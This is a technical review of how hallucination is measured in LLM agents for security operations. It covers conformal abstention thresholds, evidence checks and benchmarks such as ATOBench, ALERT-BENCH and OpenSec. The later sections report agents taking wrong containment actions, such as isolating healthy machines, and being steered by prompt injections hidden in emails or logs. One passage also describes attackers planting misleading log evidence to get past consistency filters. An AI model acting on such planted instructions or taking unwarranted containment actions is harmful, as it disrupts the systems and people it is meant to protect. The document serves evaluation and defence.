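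The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so lookahead can work well even when η is far above 0.003. For instance, an LLM that underestimates every recovery by three actions still ranks the candidates correctly. The agent recovered faster with lookahead than without it, but the theorem gives no guarantee for that agent, because nobody has shown that the agent's predictions are accurate enough.

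### Why more candidates help less than the bound implies

If lookahead always finds a good candidate when there is one, the system can fail only when all N candidates are hallucinated. Hammar and colleagues give the probability of this as h^N. At h = 30%, it would be 9% with two candidates, 2.7% with three and 0.8% with four. They therefore claim that more planning time can make the hallucination probability arbitrarily small.

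The measured rate fell roughly in a straight line as the number of candidates increased. It stayed below the theoretical curve, which the paper calculated from the upper limit on h rather than the measured rate. The paper concludes that the lookahead condition was not fully met and attributes this to the small number of simulations. This is plausible, since three simulated recoveries give a noisy average. If lookahead picked candidates at random, the rate would stay at 30% however many candidates there were. An imperfect lookahead should give a rate between 30% and the exponential curve.

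More simulations would reduce the noise, but they would not correct an LLM that predicts the wrong consequences every time. A second reason to expect a slower decline, which the paper does not discuss, is that the formula h^N treats the candidates as independent, although they all come from the same LLM reading the same logs. Suppose the LLM misreads the incident in 30% of situations and hallucinates every candidate, but hallucinates none in the other 70%. Then h is still 30%, but three candidates are all hallucinated 30% of the time, not 2.7%, and generating a hundred candidates would not lower that rate. Real incidents are presumably less extreme, but any variation in difficulty makes the probability that all candidates are hallucinated higher than h^N.

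### The consistency function and the abstention threshold

The 2026 system, which abstains when the candidates' predicted recovery times disagree too much, measures their agreement with a consistency function. For candidates with predicted remaining times T_1 to T_N and average T̄, the consistency is

λ = exp(−(β/N) × Σ(T_i − T̄)²)

The score λ is 1 when the predictions are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out. The constant β, which Hammar and colleagues set to 0.9, determines how fast the score falls. If λ is above a threshold γ, the system takes the candidate action with the shortest predicted recovery. Otherwise, it updates the prompt with feedback on the action it would have taken and tries again.

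The experiments used a consistency threshold of 0.9, which is very strict. The paper's example of good agreement uses three responses to a suspected database attack: isolating the server, blocking the offending address and updating the firewall rules. Their predicted remaining times are 10, 12 and 11 actions. The consistency of these predictions is about 0.55, so the system would abstain at this threshold. It would also abstain if the predictions were 10, 10 and 11, which have a consistency of 0.82. If the LLM predicts in whole numbers, all three predictions must be identical to meet the threshold.

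The function compares only the predicted times, so three different actions with the same predicted time get a perfect score, as does the same mistake repeated three times. Agreement is evidence that an action is good only to the extent that the LLM's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

To choose the threshold, the paper uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn a ranking of past cases into a probability guarantee. The steps are:

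1. Collect n sets of candidates in which the action that the system would pick is hallucinated. The experiment used n = 100.
2. Calculate λ for each set and sort the values from lowest to highest.
3. Choose κ, the largest acceptable chance that a hallucinated choice passes, and set the threshold at the value ranked (n + 1)(1 − κ), rounded up. With n = 100 and κ = 0.05, this is the 96th value.

If a new hallucinated case is drawn independently from the same distribution as the other 100, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places are above the threshold, so it passes with probability 5/101, just under 5%. With 100 cases, κ cannot go below about 1% unless the system always abstains.

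This 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn. With 100 cases per set, about one set in 20 would produce a threshold that lets through more than 9% of hallucinated choices.

### The share of executed actions that are hallucinated

Because every calibration case is hallucinated, the guarantee says only that at most 5% of hallucinated choices pass. The paper describes this as an upper bound of 0.05 on "the hallucination probability", which a reader could easily take to mean that at most 5% of executed actions are hallucinated. That share also depends on p, the proportion of choices that are hallucinated before filtering, and g, the proportion of good choices that pass:

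share of executed actions = κp / (κp + g(1 − p))

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 choices are hallucinated, and that 5% of the hallucinated choices and 80% of the good ones pass. The system executes 10 hallucinated actions and 640 good ones, so about 1.5% of its actions are hallucinated. If 600 choices are hallucinated and only half of the good ones pass, the same 5% pass rate for hallucinated choices gives 30 hallucinated actions and 200 good ones, so about 13% of its actions are hallucinated. Axelsson described the same base-rate effect for intrusion alarms.

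| Hallucinated before filtering | Good choices that pass | Hallucinated choices that pass | Hallucinated among executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the consistency score is a random number. The filter still satisfies the guarantee, but all it does is stop 95% of actions at random.

The loop also gives the system more than one chance to accept a hallucinated choice, because it tests a new set of candidates after each abstention. If three sets in a row led to hallucinated choices, and each choice had an independent 5% chance of passing, the system would accept one of them about 14% of the time.

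The measured rates suggest that the filter let through more than 5% of hallucinated choices. If it had stopped 95% of them and passed all the good choices, the hallucination rate should have fallen from 6% without abstention to about 0.3%, but the reported rate was 2%. Even if the filter had also stopped half of the good choices, the rate should have been about 0.6%. This may be because the test incidents differed from the calibration cases, or because the feedback changed the later candidates so that they no longer came from the distribution the guarantee covers. Cutting the rate to a third is still an improvement, but the theorem doesn't explain its size.

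Other methods do limit the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that acceptance thresholds do not generally control this share. It names COIN as a method that does, by setting its threshold using an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted answers. *ACS* (2025) describes conformal selection, which limits the expected share of errors among the selected items. Researchers have already used conformal selection to decide which LLM outputs to accept and which to send to human experts.

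*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that, for this stronger guarantee, any valid method must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases if the model's error rate μ is above the target α. To get from 60% hallucinated choices to 5%, a system would have to abstain on at least 58% of its choices. To stay near that minimum, it would need a score that separates good choices from bad ones almost perfectly. The system in the second row of the table abstains on 77% of its choices and still has a hallucination rate of 13%.

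Kotte also tested how often such guarantees are attainable, using six open-weight models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. At error targets of 20% or less, the best of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. In testing, none of the 80 had an error rate above its target. Most of the others failed because the model was wrong too often to begin with.

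### When incidents change or an attacker adapts

The sampling bound and the abstention threshold both assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose a team measures a rate of 5%, and then a new kind of incident appears with a rate of 30%. Once these incidents make up a fifth of the work, the overall rate is 10%, but the team can't detect the increase from the old labels. The lookahead condition covers every state, but a new attack technique can change what an action achieves. If the attacker now keeps a second way in, isolating one server no longer contains the attack, and the LLM's old predictions become wrong. Hammar told Help Net Security that, for highly novel attacks, the method might help only in the early stages of the response (*Using lightweight LLMs to cut incident response times and reduce hallucinations*).

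Kotte tested calibrated thresholds under such a change by setting them on one dataset and applying them to another. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting the threshold during use did not reduce that number. These were hard tests, since the models' error rates on the new data were at least 40% and the target was 10%. Adjustment worked much better for gradual change. In a test that split the data by date or source, it reduced the number of cases above the target from 15 of 25 to 1.

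He also proves that a method cannot guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it ever releases an output and learns only whether its released outputs were right. A method that received feedback on every case met the target in all 16 transfers. The system by Hammar and colleagues collects feedback only when it abstains, so it doesn't learn whether the actions it accepts are right. Also testing the accepted actions in a virtual copy of the network would provide that feedback, but every action would then need a test.

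An attacker who can influence the logs might make the problem worse by planting misleading evidence that points every candidate towards the same wrong machine. The predictions would then agree, and the hallucinated choice would pass. If half of the hallucinated choices passed instead of 5%, the share in the first row of the table would rise from 1.5% to about 14%. An attacker could also plant contradictory evidence to make the system abstain repeatedly, which would delay the response. The calibration data cannot limit either effect, because the attacker chooses the cases after the threshold is set.

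### The authors' case and the labels behind it

Hammar and colleagues argue that most other LLM tools for security depend on careful prompting, which comes with no guarantee. At a conference in February 2026, they listed this lack among the main limitations of current systems. Their threshold is an explicit setting that an organisation can adjust to require a low risk for automated responses and accept a higher one when the LLM only advises an analyst. They also note that the abstention result holds for any consistency function, so a team can substitute one designed for its own task. The result does hold for any such function, including the random score in the table, so a substitute is useful only if it separates good actions from bad ones better.

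Even with these bounds, the 2025 paper recommends that a person check most actions before execution, and Hammar told Help Net Security that operators should treat the LLM's suggestions as guidance to validate against the evidence. This suggests the bounds are most useful for showing what a team would have to measure. A vendor that claims a bounded hallucination rate should be able to state L, η or κ and explain where the number came from.

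All three methods rely on people to establish the ground truth. The sampling bound needs labelled actions, and the lookahead condition needs incidents whose outcomes someone has established. For the abstention threshold, Hammar and colleagues prompted the LLM with example incidents and checked by hand which actions were hallucinated. If 6% of choices are hallucinated, finding 100 such cases takes about 1,700 checks. According to the 2025 paper, having an operator assess every action "defeats the purpose" of using an LLM. Checking a one-off sample takes much less work, but a team would need a new sample whenever the model or the mix of incidents changed substantially.

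If labellers overlook a quarter of the hallucinated actions, a true rate of 12% looks like 9%, and a larger sample only makes the wrong figure more precise. The effect of labelling mistakes on the abstention threshold depends on which actions are mislabelled. Good actions mislabelled as hallucinated will tend to have high consistency, which raises the threshold and makes the system more cautious. Hallucinated actions mislabelled as good never enter the calibration set. If those are the plausible ones that the LLM proposes consistently, the threshold will be too low for the hallucinations that are hardest to catch.

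## Automatic checks against reference lists and recorded evidence

A program can assign some labels without anyone reading the log. It can look up every machine, file or vulnerability number an agent names in a reference list, and compare many of the agent's claims with the records it cites. Once the program exists, checking 23,000 actions takes little more work than checking 30, so sampling error matters much less. The labels can still be wrong, because the reference list may have gaps and the records may be false.

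### Does the named item exist?

The simplest check is whether each name the agent uses appears in a list of valid names. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tests deliberately vulnerable servers with Metasploit, a toolkit made up of named modules. The researchers compiled a list of 3,253 valid modules. Of the agent's 53 module calls, 16 (30.2%) named a module that does not exist.

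With only 53 calls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 44%. The calls come from ablation runs, in which the researchers removed parts of the agent. But 193 of those runs succeeded, and each success should have needed at least one module, so the 53 calls are probably only some of the total. If so, the rate depends on how the researchers chose them.

The agent also tries to repair invented names. It takes the last part of the name, finds the most similar ending in the list and substitutes that module. This repaired 10 of the 16 calls, which lowered the rate from 30% (16 of 53) for the LLM alone to 11% (6 of 53) for the whole agent. In a separate test on 78 invented names, the repair produced a working module that kept the original intent 51.95% of the time. (That percentage fits 40 out of 77, but no whole number out of 78.) Because the substitute always exists, an existence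 check after the repair would pass it even if the agent was running the wrong module.

The reference list can also be the agent's own input. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) examines rules that LLMs wrote for intrusion-detection software. A rule counts as hallucinated if it contains an IP address that was not in the prompt, or refers to a vulnerability that was neither in the prompt nor logically linked to a vulnerability in the prompt. The hallucination rate was 2.81%, and rose to 12.91% when the prompt included information about demonstration attacks. A program can check the addresses, but a person may need to judge whether vulnerabilities are logically linked.

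Checking only that a name has the right format is much weaker. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026), LLMs had to extract signs of an attack, such as IP addresses, from disguised code. Between 0% and 4.8% of their answers were invented, depending on the model. Many of the invented answers were private IP addresses, which organisations use only inside their own networks. These would pass a format check, and one might belong to a healthy machine on the reader's network.

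### Errors in the reference list

The best evidence on faulty reference lists comes from software packages. LLMs that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five recent models about 40,000 programming prompts each and found that invented names made up between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions.

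Earlier versions of the paper gave 4.6% to 6.1%, using package lists from 2025. In November 2026 Churilov checked the names against the live registries and corrected other errors, and every model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The 296 that he removed break down as follows:

- 189 were correct import names. Python code imports "yaml", for example, although the package's name is PyYAML.
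- 51 belonged to packages that already existed when the model named them.
- 44 broke the registries' naming rules, so nobody could have registered them.
- 12 were unresolved cases or spelling variants.

The outdated list therefore caused fewer errors than the rule for matching names. Removing the 44 impossible names makes sense for measuring what an attacker could register, but the model may still have invented them.

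The result of a check also depends on when it is run. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 distinct package names that the models invented. A later check would count those names as genuine, so Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time the model named it. A security team would similarly need a dated copy of its inventory, because a server that existed during an incident may be gone by the time anyone scores the log.

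### Real names in the wrong place

An existence check passes any real name, even one used wrongly, such as APP-3 in the invented incident above. Li and colleagues note that an LLM may similarly choose a real module of the wrong type or for the wrong target.

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) shows that an answer can pass a check against a reference list and still be wrong. The researchers gave ChatGPT 100 genuine CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for published vulnerabilities, and asked it to describe each one. All 100 numbers would pass a check that they exist, but 95 of the descriptions had nothing to do with the real vulnerability. ChatGPT also wrote plausible descriptions for 97 of 100 invented numbers, and when asked whether those numbers were real, it flagged none. One person rated all the answers. The model had no vulnerability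 database to consult, so an agent that looks the numbers up should do much better.

In the reverse test, ChatGPT gave the wrong number for 6 of 100 genuine descriptions. The researchers call these six numbers "fake" in the abstract, but they counted any wrong number, so some may belong to other real vulnerabilities.

Lookalike packages cause a similar problem. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) found that half of the package names they flagged as hallucinations already existed as low-quality imitations of well-known projects. An existence check would have passed all of these imitations. Raj and Sahu caught them with a classifier that uses the package's name and registry data, but a classifier also makes errors.

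A better check tests whether details belong together, such as a CVE number and the affected product, or a module and the service it targets. Li and colleagues' list already records each module's service and operating system, so a program could compare those with the target's. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the agent had picked the right target.

### Invented actions, inputs and results

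Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *AttackPilot*, built an agent that tests whether machine-learning services leak private information. They also gave the job to an earlier agent, MLAgentBench, and found three types of hallucination in its logs. A program could count each type by comparing the log with a different reference:

| Type | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Invented action | "Change Directory", which was not an available action | The agent's list of actions |
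| Invented input | A placeholder such as "path/to/eval_dataset" in place of a real location | The files that exist |
| Invented result | A performance figure for a test whose results were missing from the context | The recorded output of that test |

Invented actions and inputs usually cause an error message, but an invented result can end up in a report without causing one. Invented results are also the hardest to check. An agent may legitimately round a number or average two results, so a correct figure in its report may not appear in the log. An invented figure may also match an unrelated number in the log by chance. The checking program therefore needs information about which result each figure is supposed to describe.

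### Does the record support the claim?

An evidence check splits a report into claims, links each claim to a log entry and tests whether the entry supports it. *Holmes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses an agent to investigate floods of traffic meant to overwhelm cloud services, creates these links by instructing the agent to quote the record word for word in every item of evidence. A program can then search the record for each quotation, which will catch quotations the agent invented but not real ones it misinterpreted. OpenSec, a set of replayed incidents, applies a related evidence check to actions with its evidence-gated action rate.

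Suppose an agent claims, "After 286 attempts, someone logged in as daryl from 127.0.0.1", and cites Eilertsen and colleagues' log entry of 286 failed logins as evidence.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the cited entry exist? | Yes |
| Does it contain "286", "daryl" and "127.0.0.1"? | Yes |
| Does it record a successful login? | No, only failures |

The citation is real and accurate, but the entry does not show that anyone logged in. A program can catch this automatically only if the claim is split into separate fields, including one for the outcome of the login. An LLM usually has to extract these fields from free text, and it can make mistakes. A claim such as "this was probably credential abuse" is an interpretation, so no single field can confirm or refute it.

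Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, turn this kind of check into a score for incident reports:

F = (number of claims that match a fact in the evidence) / (number of claims in the report)

The hallucination rate per claim is 1 − F. Their system raised F from 0.68 to 0.92, so the share of unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08. The system rewrites any report whose F is below a threshold, so some of the improvement may come from optimising the score itself. The "facts" include another model's estimate of how far the attack has progressed. If that estimate is wrong, a false claim based on it still counts as supported.

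The log must also show which record each citation refers to. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 64 saved actions by agents in a simulated bank. In one, an agent sent money to an account number that appeared in a bill and cited "in-3" as its source. A separate table showed that "in-3" meant the bill. Without this table, a reader can see that the number appears in the bill but can't establish that the agent cited the bill.

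Yun and colleagues removed the table and asked two LLMs which records the agents had cited. In 28 cases, the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an unsupported assertion in 26 of them. Of those assertions, 22 happened to be correct, so scoring against the full record would have counted them as successes. With the table restored, the same model gave supported answers in 24 of the 28 cases.

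A simple program that matched text and looked up entries in the table answered or abstained correctly in all 64 cases, with or without the table. This is unsurprising because the program applied the same rules that defined a correct answer, but it shows that a question this narrow doesn't need an LLM.

Recorded evidence is not always enough to decide whether a claim is true. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's signed log passes its integrity check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside the logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account.

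Undecidable claims need their own label. If 80 of 100 claims are supported, 5 are contradicted and 15 are undecidable, the hallucination rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The actual rate depends partly on whether the agent ever had the missing records. If it did, and they were later lost from the log, the claims may have been well supported at the time.

### When the evidence itself is false

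*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that received false evidence. The agents looked for weaknesses in a practice website, and a program altered some of the site's responses before the agents saw them but left the weaknesses in place. Each altered run was paired with an unaltered run that used the same model, task and budget. There were 15 pairs for each combination of five models and three weaknesses, for a total of 225 pairs, or 450 runs.

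A run counted as "grounded verification" only if the agent obtained the required evidence, reported the weakness as confirmed, and had support for that report in the log.

| Weakness | False evidence | Grounded, unaltered | Grounded, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user can read another user's shopping basket | The first two attempts appear to return the user's own basket | 45.3% | 40.0% |
| The login token exposes a scrambled form of the password | The first token leaves it out, but later ones include it | 84.0% | 58.7% |
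| The site's database is open to injected commands | Successful tests of the usual kinds always look like failures | 44.0% | 0% |

A program determined whether the agent had obtained the evidence. Two model judges labelled the 450 reports and agreed on 416, a third resolved the rest, and a human expert audited all the labels.

An agent that finds no proof and says so scores zero without making a false claim, so the 0% does not mean that every agent hallucinated. In a further test with one model and twice the time limit, the agent reported the database weakness as confirmed in 16 of 18 unaltered runs and none of the 18 altered ones. The false evidence mostly led it to miss a real weakness rather than invent one.

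In one altered run from the main experiment, however, the agent presented the result of a wildcard search as proof of the database weakness. The site did have that weakness, so a check against the ground truth would pass the claim, but an evidence check would mark it as unsupported.

In the opposite case, an agent accurately repeats false information planted in its input. For example, a login test succeeds, but the response is altered to show a failure, and the agent reports that the test failed. Like the earlier claim about APP-3, this report matches the input but not the facts, so *PackMonitor* (2026) would class it as a "factuality" hallucination. It seems better to count it separately as "supported but false", because correcting it requires independent evidence, and reading the same response more carefully would not help.

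That label should cover only what the response showed. If the agent concludes from one failed test that the site has no such weakness, that claim is unsupported even if the response was genuine. Chen and colleagues also told their agents that no statement from the website could by itself establish or rule out a weakness. An agent that ruled one out based only on such a statement would be disregarding its instructions, which Zhang and colleagues count as a form of hallucination.

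The label also shouldn't cover an agent that has already seen evidence against the falsehood. Tao and Yin (2026) found in *When Tools Silently Lie* that false tool results lowered the success of data-analysis agents by 26 to 39 percentage points, and that agents sometimes adopted a wrong answer even after checking it. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with three tools in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68.0% of those from web search. Some models stated the correct answer in their reasoning.

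A program that checks only the cited entry would pass these answers, because the corrupted result supports them. The program has to compare each claim with everything relevant in the log. Even then, it can't reject a claim just because it conflicts with an entry. In one altered ATOBench run, an agent asked for another user's basket and received its own. It noticed the mismatch, requested a third user's basket and obtained genuine proof of the weakness. Its final report was correct, although it conflicted with the false response still in the log.

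## Replayed incidents with hidden answers

Chen and colleagues could tell true evidence from false in ATOBench because they had planted the false evidence themselves. Staged attacks give evaluators the same advantage. Researchers attack a test network, keep notes on each step, and later give an agent the network's records without the notes. A program then compares the agent's decisions with the notes.

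### Staging an attack

ALERT-BENCH, the set of 1,247 alerts from Tsegai and colleagues, replays logs that the Austrian Institute of Technology recorded in 2022 on test networks resembling a company's. Software feeds the logs in their original order into Wazuh, which collects logs and raises alerts. The agent receives one alert at a time and can search the rest. Because the agent can't change a recorded attack, the replay is fine for triage but can't show what would have happened if the agent had isolated a server.

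*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates the attack instead. Each scenario specifies in advance which machines, accounts and domains the attacker uses. The attacker is another LLM, restricted to a fixed sequence of moves, and it keeps advancing until the agent contains it.

For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke into ten cloud computers and took snapshots of their disks. They attacked over real network protocols rather than simply placing malicious files on the disks, so the snapshots contain the traces an attack naturally leaves. Security experts then turned these traces into 280 checkpoints, such as whether the agent found a particular problem and planned an adequate fix.

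Although the answers are hidden during the run, an LLM may have seen a public dataset, or articles about it, in training. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) describes two precautions in a benchmark for incident analysis: removing details that might prompt a model to recall the case, and using tasks published after the model's training data ends. ALERT-BENCH uses a 2022 recording and mostly tests a 2025 model, so memorisation is possible, although the poor results suggest it didn't help much.

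### How ALERT-BENCH labels an alert

The people who made the recording labeled the individual log events that were part of the attack. A program looks for the labeled event that triggered each Wazuh alert, and it matches alerts from Suricata, which monitors network traffic, by connection. An alert that matches no labeled event counts as harmless.

If the annotators missed a trace of the attack, the alert it triggered is labelled harmless, and an agent's decision to escalate it counts as a false positive. The opposite error, labelling a harmless alert as an attack, seems less likely because an attack label requires a specific match.

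Matching individual events is safer than labelling by time. *DeepChronos* (2026), which tests attack detection on the same recordings, notes that the people who made the recordings started the data theft near the beginning, before the other stages of the attack. They wanted to challenge detectors that assume early traffic is harmless. A labeller who made the same assumption would mislabel the data theft. *DeepChronos* also points out that some stages leave no trace in network traffic, so an agent that could search only that traffic could not find them.

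The share of attack alerts also depends heavily on the detection software. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) uses a published alert dataset based on these recordings and counts 7,661 attack alerts among 23,116 from Wazuh (33%), but only 44 among 9,186 from Suricata (about 0.5%).

Tsegai and colleagues used the scenario with the fewest alerts of the eight available, because they wanted to run several kinds of agent on it. It covers four days. Of the 225 attack alerts in their sample, 126 come from a search for hidden directories on a web server, 94 from a scan for weaknesses in the website software WordPress, and only five from anything else.

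### Five ways to investigate an alert

The study ran five methods on every alert, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct chooses each search after reading the last result, up to a limit of five.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it.
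- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before it revises the decision.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best, missing 40.4% of the attack alerts. CoVe missed 70.2%, although it used more than six times as much text per alert. The other three methods missed between 51% and 54%.

Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. The table shows this for three methods, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

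| Method | Attack alerts missed | Missed when no search found records | Missed when a search found records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 of 225 | 44 of 55 (80.0%) | 47 of 170 (27.6%) |
| ReAct | 116 of 225 | 69 of 70 (98.6%) | 47 of 155 (30.3%) |
| Self-Refine | 115 of 225 | 50 of 52 (96.2%) | 65 of 173 (37.6%) |

ReAct missed 25 more attack alerts than Direct-Prompt, and the whole difference comes from investigations that found no records. When a search found records, each method missed 47. The empty results may not have caused the extra misses, since the alerts with no related records may also be the hardest. But the agents didn't treat an empty result as a reason to be careful. Four of the five methods retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although only closing ends the investigation.

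Across the five methods, closing an alert after finding nothing was correct 82% of the time (937 right, 211 wrong). In a real SOC, where far fewer alerts come from attacks, nearly all such closures would be correct.

Asking the model to review its own decisions made them less accurate overall. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. It mostly turned closures into escalations, and raised false positives from 8 to 65. CoVe corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong, but its most damaging changes turned escalations into closures, which cut the number of attacks caught from 121 to 67.

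Together, the five methods caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), counting an alert as caught if at least one method escalated it. Some of that could be luck, because each alert had five chances to be escalated. But by the same count, the methods escalated only 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (14%), so the evidence needed to catch most of the attacks was available to the methods.

### Which of these errors are hallucinations?

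ALERT-BENCH scores the decision to close or escalate. Each agent also writes a justification, but the study doesn't report how often those justifications contain unsupported claims. Its false-negative rates therefore can't be read as hallucination rates. Suppose an agent wrongly closes an alert after one empty search. Its justification might be any of these:

- "My search found no related records." This is true, and the mistake is to close the alert on such thin evidence.
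- "There was no other suspicious activity." This is a hallucinated claim, because one search can't support it.
- "The logs show a scheduled maintenance scan." This is also a hallucinated claim, and the agent has invented the evidence.

All three would count as the same false negative. Of the 602 misses in the study, 211 (35%) ended without any records, and any of the three could have occurred in those investigations. In the other 391, the agent had records but might have misread them, or read them correctly and judged them unimportant.

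Stopping the search too early probably explains some of the misses, since every method averaged fewer searches than its limit allowed and the agents often stopped before reaching it. The changes Self-Refine made during review look more like unstable judgement, because 74 of the 95 were made without any new records. In those cases the model reached opposite conclusions from the same evidence, which it can do without inventing anything when the evidence is ambiguous.

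The broader definition from Zhang and colleagues would include more of the misses. According to the instructions for AIDA, Tsegai and colleagues' own agent, the only sign of an attack in a scan is often a detail in the alert, such as the name of a scanning tool. An agent that ignores this detail because its searches found nothing is unfaithful to what it observed. Somebody would have to compare each justification with the alert to count such cases.

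### A lookup that scores 0.99

The ALERT-BENCH sample has a weakness that affects every score on it. Each alert carries the number of the detection rule that raised it. Two rules, both for web-server errors, account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones:

| Detection rule | Attack | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 31101: web server error | 187 | 0 |
| 31151: repeated errors from the same source | 33 | 0 |
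| All other rules | 5 | 1,022 |

A program that escalated these two rules and closed everything else would catch 220 attacks, miss 5 and raise no false alarms. The study's main score is F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that are real. For the lookup it would be

F1 = 2 × 220 / (2 × 220 + 0 + 5) = 0.989

The five methods scored between 0.371 and 0.744, and AIDA scored 0.958, so a two-line program that reads no logs would beat them all.

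The lookup has an unfair advantage because whoever writes it must already know which rules separate the two classes. In a working SOC, a web-server error often means only that somebody followed a broken link. Tsegai and colleagues mention that the attack alerts are concentrated in these two rules, but they don't report a lookup baseline. They left out classifiers that need labelled data from the protected site, and the same reason would exclude the lookup.

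Even so, the lookup shows how little variety the sample contains. An agent can do well or badly depending on whether it decides, once, that bursts of web-server errors are suspicious. The published confidence intervals treat the 225 attack alerts as separate pieces of evidence, although 220 come from two scans, so the true uncertainty about how these methods would handle a different attack is much larger. The study used a second scenario, with 20 attack alerts among 337, but only to test AIDA.

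Limited variety is common in this field. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review by a security company's research team, criticises Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench for using eight attacks on one fictional organisation. The review also notes that the benchmark's results come without confidence intervals. Publishing the best simple rule's score next to an agent's would at least show how well such shortcuts work.

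### OpenSec: acting on the wrong target

OpenSec tests how well an agent contains a simulated attack. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, and it can isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account. Meanwhile, the simulated attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to steal it. OpenSec scores only the containment actions that the agent carries out, not those it recommends in its report.

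He ran four models on 40 episodes each. The fourth column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Wrong containment, as a share of episodes with any | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 (82.5%) | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
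| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 (65%) | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 (57.5%) | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 (45%) | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

The third column, which Barnes calls the "false positive rate", is the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action. This differs from the false-positive rate in triage. GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 82.5% of episodes, which doesn't mean that 82.5% of its containment actions were wrong. OpenSec also reports the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions per episode, which was nearly the same for all four models (0.42 to 0.44). If that ratio also holds when the actions are pooled across episodes, about 30% of each model's containment actions were wrong.

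Forty episodes leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which works well for small samples) is 68% to 91% for 33 out of 40, and 31% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's 18 out of 40. The difference between these two results is probably real, but DeepSeek 3.2 and Gemini 3 differ by only three episodes, which could easily be chance.

The intervals may need to be wider still. The paper lists 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty level that Barnes used, but states that the test used 40. If he ran each of the 20 twice, both runs would probably tend to be wrong on the same scenarios. In the extreme case, where the second run added no information, the interval for GPT-5.2 would be about 61% to 93%.

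The fourth column shows that Sonnet's lower rate comes mostly from acting less often. In the episodes where it acted, it got something wrong 72% of the time, about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. In the other 15 episodes it contained nothing, and OpenSec doesn't penalise an agent for letting the attacker continue. Sonnet received the lowest total score of the four models, 2.37, while GPT-5.2 received 3.07 despite its many wrong actions. Correct containment earns a full point, and a wrong action loses half a point, up to a cap.

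### Haste, planted evidence and invention

OpenSec's evidence-gated action rate is the share of an agent's containment actions that it took after fetching trusted evidence about the target. The rate ranged from 37.5% to 54.2% across models, so each model took roughly half or more of its actions without first fetching such evidence. Some of those actions may still have been correct, or may have been based on real evidence from a source that OpenSec does not class as trusted.

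The evidence-gated rate also doesn't depend on what the evidence showed. An agent could fetch a trusted log showing that a computer is healthy, isolate that computer anyway, and get credit for checking. DeepSeek 3.2 had the best evidence-gated rate but made wrong containments in more episodes than Gemini 3 or Sonnet. Neither 1 minus the evidence-gated rate nor the share of episodes with a wrong containment is a hallucination rate.

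Barnes blames a lack of restraint. He reports that all four models identified the real threat when they acted, but also contained other things. GPT-5.2 first acted at about step 4 on average, after seeing only about a quarter of the episode, which looks more like haste than fabrication. OpenSec's fixed list of correct targets may also penalise reasonable caution. Isolating a machine that the attacker hasn't reached yet would presumably count as wrong, though some responders might do the same.

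Other wrong actions come from prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in emails or logs to steer an AI system. OpenSec counts a violation when an action contains a name that appeared only in the planted text. The most effective injections imitated ordinary security material and succeeded in 15% to 25% of episodes, depending on the model. The agent didn't invent these names, so actions that use them resemble the "supported but false" claims in ATOBench. In a simulation, the evaluator knows exactly which text was planted, so a program can label the violations.

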